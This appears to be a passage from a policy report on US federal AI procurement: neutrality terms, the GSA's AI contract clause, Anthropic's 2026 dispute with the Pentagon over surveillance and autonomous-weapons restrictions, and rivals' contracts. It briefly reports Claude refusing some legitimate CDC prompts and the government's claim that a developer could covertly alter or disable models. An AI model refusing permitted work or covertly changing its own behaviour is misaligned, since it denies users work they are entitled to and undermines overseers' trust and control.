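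Paying by use partly solves this. An agency that hasn't committed to a minimum can cut its spending as soon as it becomes unhappy, and the supplier loses real revenue. The sums are still small for a frontier developer. If all 3.5 million employees used $200 of tokens a year after the discount, agencies would spend $700 million. Even if all of that went to Anthropic, it would be about 1% of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

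## US federal contract terms on model neutrality and permitted use

In 2025 and 2026, while agencies were buying AI at a discount, federal officials also tried to change what they bought by writing contract terms for every AI supplier. The terms covered the political neutrality of a model's answers and the developer's right to restrict how agencies used the model. Standard terms save the government from bargaining with each developer separately, but if every good supplier objects to the same term, the government has no good alternative.

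### The order on "woke AI" and the budget office's guidance

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

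The order relies on the government's position as a customer. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model.

The order gave suppliers an easy way to meet part of its neutrality principle. They could disclose ideological judgments in a model through documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. A developer could arguably keep a contested judgment in its model as long as it disclosed that judgment.

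The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, set a low minimum when it turned the order into instructions for agencies. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, an agency must ask for four things:

- the usage policy
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
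- a way to report biased answers, for which a general inbox will do

Frontier developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the guidance mainly as a set of disclosure rules. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies but had to amend existing contracts only where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and it does not apply to national security systems.

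OMB also recognised that agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, as they did in most of the one-dollar deals. It noted that the information an agency can get in those cases depends on the developer's "willingness" to cooperate. Resellers can promise that a model is neutral even though they can't retrain it.

Disclosure could still influence developers indirectly. OMB lets agencies use the documents when they compare bids, so a developer with poor bias scores might improve its model to win a contract. This would work only if agencies gave the scores real weight against price and quality.

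### The March 2026 draft clause

The GSA's draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The systems could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy. The GSA released the draft on 6 March, days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

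*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the clause as extending the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic to every AI vendor and reversing a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms.

The draft was less sweeping than that wording suggests, because it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. Baker Botts concludes that it was aimed at system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use. A developer might have had to switch off a filter that blocked a request, but could have kept a refusal the model learned in training. If the clause had taken effect, it would have given developers a reason to train models to follow the restrictions they cared about instead of enforcing them with filters.

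Agencies and suppliers could also have negotiated the licence away. The draft let them revise several parts of the clause when an agency placed an order, including the part on permitted use but not the neutrality requirements. A developer with a popular model could therefore have tried to restore its restrictions on use one agency at a time.

On neutrality, suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. This put more pressure on suppliers than OMB's minimum, because they could not pass an undisclosed test by submitting documents.

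### How the terms changed after suppliers objected

The GSA had hoped to add the clause to its schedule contracts quickly, but postponed it and extended the comment deadline to 3 April. It then published a revised draft on 17 June and asked for comments again (GSA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this version narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and protected suppliers' trade secrets. The PSC, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026).

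Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* calls the neutrality requirement the only area where the June draft was stricter, because suppliers now had to ensure that a model followed the principles, no matter how much effort that took.

Suppliers objected strongly. BSA, a software industry group, called the neutrality provisions "infeasible". ACT (2026), which represents app developers, wanted the government to describe its benchmarks when it signed a contract and to give suppliers time to fix problems. It also feared that the principles would cover ordinary decisions about training data. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

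The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. Will found that it removed the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The table also draws on Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and on Alston & Bird's account of the June draft.

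| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Must ensure the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for models from US companies | Some foreign-control rules, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
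| Cost of removing a model after termination | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays up to a cap | Supplier pays up to 25% of the order |
| AI inside ordinary software | No exemption | Exempt in common commercial products | Covers office tools in which AI is a material feature |

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from the GSA's usual purchasing rules. It stays in force until the GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, and the GSA planned to include it in a schedule update on 6 November. The final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but Will's account does not indicate whether it restores the March licence.

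The final clause still gives the government some influence over how models behave. Officials can test them for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can ask for documents on the neutrality principles. The executive order still applies, so the GSA could not have abandoned neutrality. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that the wording leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a supplier, but he thinks it is much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts.

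The financial penalty is now very small for cheap contracts. If the cap applies to the price of an order, a supplier that sold an agency a year of AI service for $1 would owe at most 25 cents for its removal, compared with $300,000 on a $1.2 million order. A developer would worry more about bad publicity from losing a contract over political bias.

The changes show that suppliers had some bargaining power, though not how much. Even Palantir, which depends heavily on government sales, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. But objecting to a draft is easy, because it puts no existing contract at immediate risk and trade groups can do it on behalf of many companies at once. If the same companies had jointly refused to sell, they might have broken antitrust law.

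The GSA may also have softened the neutrality term because it was unworkable. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised the one-dollar deals, welcomed its removal and said the changes reflected how unworkable it was, both technically and contractually. If suppliers could not meet the term, dropping it does not necessarily show that they had more bargaining power than the government.

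### Whether the terms change the models

A developer can meet OMB's minimum with paperwork, without changing its model. Even the March draft relied heavily on "existing commercial documentation" to prove compliance. A supplier might have to do more mainly because of the government's own tests, whose effect depends on whether agencies run them and act on poor results.

If models did become more neutral after July 2025, it would also be hard to prove that federal purchasing was the cause, because businesses and ordinary users don't want a politically biased chatbot either. The order's first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. This was Google's Gemini, and Google paused the feature in February 2024 after public ridicule in its main market, 17 months before the order and before any federal neutrality term existed.

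Better evidence of leverage would be a developer changing its model soon after a government test, when commercial customers had not asked for the change. Changing only the government's copy would show leverage over that copy. If the developer also changed the version it sold to everyone else, the government's leverage would extend well beyond its share of sales.

### How a government standard spreads to other customers

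A small buyer's standard can spread because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. A developer with a separate government version has to test every update twice and track which customers have which settings. To avoid this, it may give everyone the government's version. It can also keep the versions separate or refuse the contract, and it will tend to choose whichever option costs least.

Suppose a government account earns a developer $50 million a year in profit, and the government wants a change that would cost $1 million to make. If no other customer minds, the developer makes the change for everyone. If the change would drive away commercial business worth $200 million in profit, but a separate system prompt and filters for the government would cost $5 million, the developer makes a separate version. If the change requires a separately trained model that costs $100 million, the developer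 is better off giving up the account.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a standard spreads most easily when other customers want it or don't care. The government then needs little leverage. When other customers dislike the standard, a cheap separate version lets the developer satisfy the government without changing its main product.

Developers can clearly offer separate versions to government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov and Google does with Gemini for Government. A different product name does not prove that the underlying model behaves differently, but these companies already have ways to serve government customers separately. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and classified national security AI, with different data and rules. The neutrality guidance is optional for classified work, so this forecast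 has little bearing on an ordinary chatbot at the Department of Transportation.

The March draft would have encouraged developers to make separate versions for government and commercial customers. It provided for tests of a system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a supplier could have passed by adjusting only the government's settings. It also reserved any model customised under the contract for the government's exclusive use. A developer that trained a more neutral model for an agency could not have sold that model to anyone else without permission, and would have had to develop the same improvement independently to offer it commercially.

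Two features of the final clause, however, could also affect products sold to other customers. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful, so a developer that sells the same model to everyone would have to check its general updates for these effects. The clause also covers office software with important AI features, which the June draft might have exempted. A company that sells such software to millions of businesses has a strong reason not to maintain a separate government version.

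Contract terms can also spread when private buyers copy them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies borrow the GSA's approach to model changes, which gives the buyer advance notice, access to the new model and a chance to test it, but cautions that a private buyer can't assume it has the GSA's bargaining power. The recommendation suggests which terms could spread, since many customers would like time to test a new model before they lose the old one. However, it is one blogger's advice and doesn't show that companies have adopted the terms.

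### When a state wants different terms

State governments also buy AI, and their requirements could conflict with federal ones. Suppose California required a chatbot to filter out answers that might encourage discrimination in hiring, and a federal agency considered that filter ideological. The developer would have to make two versions or give up one customer. Either government's standard would then be less likely to reach the developer's other customers.

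OMB lets federal agencies ask developers about changes made to a model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The March draft would have required a similar disclosure within 30 days of an award. Neither OMB nor the draft banned such changes, but an agency could have counted them against a supplier when choosing between bids.

A state that buys through the GSA has less freedom to set its own terms. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer their GSA prices to state and local governments, and the March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to use the GSA's purchasing services. A state might therefore have received the federal terms along with the discount. For different terms, it could have tried to change the clause's negotiable parts, or bought directly and perhaps paid more.

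The federal government can also challenge state laws, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a presidential order had directed officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws to challenge in court, but that they missed their March deadline. If a developer dropped a state-required safeguard because it expected a court to strike down the law, federal purchasing would explain little of that decision.

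## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

The GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have let civilian agencies use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's own policy. The Pentagon had just failed to get the same right from Anthropic, which had refused to give up two restrictions. The government had responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. The dispute is an unusually direct test of leverage over a frontier developer because the government made a specific demand, set a deadline and then carried out most of its threats.

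### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But according to a 27 August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

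Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It could not see what officials asked Claude, so it might never have found out if they had broken the terms. It also could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it.

At first, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

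Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Pentagon won these concessions before anyone had mentioned a supply-chain risk. It is hard to say how much leverage this took, because Anthropic may not have cared much about the restrictions it dropped.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because Hegseth would have had to back down publicly to grant Anthropic an exception, and other developers could then have asked for the same treatment.

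### The ultimatum and the government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, and that suppliers would never hold a veto over it.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He said he might instead use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

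Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

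Agencies began to comply the same day. The GSA removed Claude from USAi, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. State Department officials were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. Within a week, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security had also acted, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

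The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services and relied on two statutes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

- **Section 3252** of the laws on the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces.
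- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** gives agencies a similar power. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, reported that a designation under this law could spread to civilian agencies after a review involving several of them.

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute.

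### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto". He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a software company for permission during an operation.

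A restriction can also cause trouble when the two sides disagree about what it covers. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing terms clearly allowed. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use. In its April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit still listed the disagreement among its reasons for not forcing the Pentagon to keep Claude during a war.

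The government also had an example of a developer's safeguards blocking legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the agency does not seem to have suspected bad faith.

Outside supporters made the Pentagon's argument more mildly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer was concerned about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

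This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not show that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Michael also made that claim in his memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, the government stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its argument that it no longer trusted the company.

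### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended the two restrictions on different grounds. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A more reliable model might remove this objection.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because, it argued, existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The law may allow an agency to hold records on millions of people partly because no team of analysts could read them all. If so, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would protect Americans less than it seems to, because a model could read all those records.

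Anthropic also told the court that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its history supports this claim, though companies often make similar ones. Anthropic had kept both restrictions in every version of its Pentagon policy, long before it had a public position to defend.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic says the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic resisted the term but made clear that it could accept an orderly exit, so the threat to stop buying was unlikely to change its position.

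The weakest part of Anthropic's position is that nobody elected the company. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it, and a country may not want its military's options to depend on the ethical judgment of whichever company has the best model. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could buy a different model. This argument was less persuasive than usual in February 2026, because Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems.

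### What Anthropic stood to lose

The government threatened four kinds of loss, and the money from the Pentagon was a small part of the total. The first two figures in the table come from the forecast that Anthropic's head of public sector gave the court in March, and the third comes from its finance chief, Krishna Rao.

| Who would stop buying | What Anthropic expected to lose | Could a private customer of the same size make this threat? |
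|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | More than $150 million a year | Yes |
| Other public-sector customers | About $350 million a year | Only if it controlled them, as a parent company controls its subsidiaries |
| Military contractors | 50% to 100% of revenue from contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | Only for work done for that customer |
| Other companies | No separate estimate | No, beyond giving the supplier a bad reference |

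Rao put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". If it was $2 billion, about the lowest figure that fits the phrase, the Pentagon's own business would have accounted for less than 8% of the loss and the whole public sector for a quarter. The rest would have come from private companies that were afraid of the government or obeying its orders.

The range of 50% to 100% for military contractors is wide, probably because nobody knew whether they would obey Hegseth's whole ban or only stop using Claude for Pentagon work.

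A cautious contractor might obey the whole ban even if its lawyers thought it illegal. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in profit from Pentagon contracts, and Claude saves it $2 million a year compared with the next-best model. If keeping Claude carries more than a 2% chance of losing the Pentagon work, the company should drop it. These numbers are invented, but the real comparison was probably just as lopsided for many contractors, because they could do without a particular AI model far more easily than without the Pentagon's business.

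Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

The evidence about ordinary commercial customers is thinner. In March, Anthropic's lawyer reported 100 requests to pause or cancel contracts. The August ruling instead describes more than 100 business customers contacting the company to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", which is weaker evidence because such enquiries may not lead to lost business. The ruling gives details of only one deal that Anthropic lost. A partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency with no role in the dispute.

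### What happened to the business

The government cited Anthropic's rapid growth in court as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, gave this little weight because Anthropic had been growing under the protection of her 26 March injunction. The injunction blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and the designation under Section 3252.

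Rapid growth would also have hidden the losses that Rao predicted. A loss of $2 billion would have been 11% of the revenue that Anthropic was on track for in February, but only about 4% of the 2026 total that looked likely by autumn. Total revenue therefore cannot show whether frightened customers cost the company a large sum or almost nothing.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, so the Pentagon could go on excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic grew very quickly anyway, which strongly suggests that it could do without the Pentagon as a customer. Its growth is much weaker evidence of whether it could have survived a boycott by every military contractor, because Hegseth's wider ban was in force for only 27 days before the injunction.

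It is unclear whether the Pentagon formally ended its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit said in April that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company, but in the California case the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

The civilian sales largely survived, and the GSA later agreed a new discount with Anthropic. Some security agencies also wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April the company announced that it would use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it, according to news reports cited in the August ruling. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials.

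Anthropic's October prospectus still warned that the dispute could cost it revenue. Companies list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves against later complaints from investors, so the warning was not a neutral forecast, and neither were Anthropic's claims in court. But it was more than a formality, because by then Anthropic had lost one of its two court cases.

### What the California court left the government able to threaten

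Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that Section 3252 did not cover its conduct. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, according to an article in Lawfare. The government had never before applied the supply-chain risk label to an American company, according to an earlier ruling in the case (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*).

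None of this obliged the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her injunction had let it move to other suppliers by lawful means. The ruling therefore did not weaken the Pentagon's threat to take its own business elsewhere.

Lin's reasoning depended on the distinction between the government as a customer and as a sovereign. When the government manages its contracts, US courts give it more freedom to react to what a contractor says. Lin found that the government had gone far beyond managing a contract by permanently barring Anthropic from all federal work, telling private companies to boycott it, and publicly denouncing it as a warning to others. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test that applies to the government as a customer.

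In one way, a government has less leverage as a customer than a private company does. A bank can drop a software supplier because the supplier's chief executive insulted the bank in a newspaper, but in Lin's view, a US agency that ended a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The agency can still refuse to buy on terms it dislikes, so long as the terms are the real reason.

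Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic has no legal basis, as the government conceded. Yet Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without defending it in court, because it has wide discretion over which contractors it hires. It could quietly pass over those that kept dealing with Anthropic, and a contractor that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove why.

### What the D.C. Circuit added

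The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that it could exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or its contractors, was a security risk covered by the law. The majority also held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits and that weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

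Katsas and Rao had signalled this view at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that they thought AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Under this approach, the government does not have to show that the supplier intends harm.

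Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic's conduct met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

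The ruling could affect every frontier developer, because all large language models are unpredictable and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no more of a black box than its competitors. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough to justify using the law, the Pentagon could use it against any developer with which it has a dispute over contract terms.

The Pentagon could also act quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. The D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation anyway. A future defence secretary could therefore threaten to exclude a supplier and do so within days, well before a court could examine the reasons.

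The power the D.C. Circuit upheld is much narrower than the one Hegseth claimed. In April the court noted that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. It called the threat to Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" and quoted Amodei's statement that the designation would leave the vast majority of customers unaffected. Anthropic had said this to calm its customers, but the statement weakened its argument in court that it needed urgent relief.

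Contractors may restrict their use of Anthropic's products more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that government contractors assess whether to stop using the products entirely. Keeping Claude out of Pentagon work while using it for everything else takes effort, and an employee may make a mistake. For a company that does most of its business with the military, a complete ban may be cheaper than enforcing a partial one.

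Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California decision may not be final either, because the government had appealed against the March injunction and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

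### Why the threat failed

The government did not get the two restrictions removed. Anthropic refused before the deadline, sued after the designation and was still fighting in court in November. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides may have been close to a compromise in which the company might have conceded something, but nobody signed the draft.

The Pentagon's purchases were too small to change Anthropic's decision, and its larger threats were too easy to challenge in court. Of the four kinds of loss, the Pentagon could confidently impose only the first. The others depended on the president's order, a boycott with no legal basis, and the fears of companies outside the dispute. A developer with good lawyers could expect a judge to block some of this, and a judge did so within a month.

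The government also handled the threat badly. A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by giving in, but the president announced the punishment before the deadline had passed. The government later told the California court it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Anthropic could not have known that in February, but another supplier could now conclude that giving in may not prevent punishment.

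Hegseth may have cared less about changing Anthropic's mind than about discouraging others. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, and that the likely audience was other AI developers and defence contractors. The designation could have discouraged them without changing Anthropic's mind. Even then, it would be poor evidence of purchasing leverage, because no private customer could have made the same threat.

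## Why OpenAI, Google, xAI and others accepted the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's three main rivals all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. xAI agreed before the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI a few hours afterwards and Google two months later. Their contracts differed, however, and OpenAI obtained a limit on surveillance close to the one Anthropic had wanted.

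### Who agreed, and when

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI already supplied the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and had lifted their ordinary safeguards to do so. The any-lawful-use term hardly mattered on those systems, where one source told Axios that people would use the models to make PowerPoint slides a bit faster. It mattered much more on classified networks, where the armed forces plan operations and Claude was still the only model.

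xAI told officials early on that it would accept the term at any level of classification. It had signed by 23 February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The same report described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal, although the Pentagon had just revived the talks with new urgency. Four days later OpenAI had one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the agreement late on Friday 27 February, the day Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic.

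Altman went back to the Pentagon almost immediately to ask for changes, and OpenAI published extra wording on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording at that point but not formally signed it. Google's agreement became public on 28 April, when The Information reported that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group. News reports counted six, seven or eight companies, but the Pentagon's own announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight:

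- SpaceX, which owns xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the list initially had seven companies and that Oracle joined a few hours later. Some of the eight had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay them, if anything.

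The list overstates how many developers gave up their restrictions. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on it largely because they run the data centres that other companies' models need, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model. Only OpenAI, Google and xAI were in roughly Anthropic's position, because each had a leading model of its own and had to decide how it could be used.

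### What the contracts allow

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The extract allows use for "all lawful purposes", as Hegseth had ordered in January, but adds limits. One bars the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That limit adds little to the rules the Pentagon already had. Warren notes that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Pentagon officials decide what is appropriate. OpenAI says its contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they change later. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing weapons, while the sentence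 about human control refers to policy in general.

The limit on surveillance is stronger, but only because OpenAI renegotiated it. The first version restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information", which left out the location, browsing and financial records that anyone can buy from data brokers. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not deliberately track or monitor Americans, even with data it has bought. This goes further than existing law, which allows agencies to buy such data and analyse it with AI, according to legal experts who spoke to Nolan. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

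The new wording still has gaps. It covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that an agency picks up while looking for something else. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that this phrase makes the promise no stricter than the law.

Google's terms look weaker. Its contract states that Gemini "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads this as a duty to remove any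 safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance, even with purchased data | A statement of intent, probably not binding | No published limit |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | A statement of intent, probably not binding | No published limit |
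| Control of safeguards | OpenAI | Google, but it must adjust them on request | Not public |

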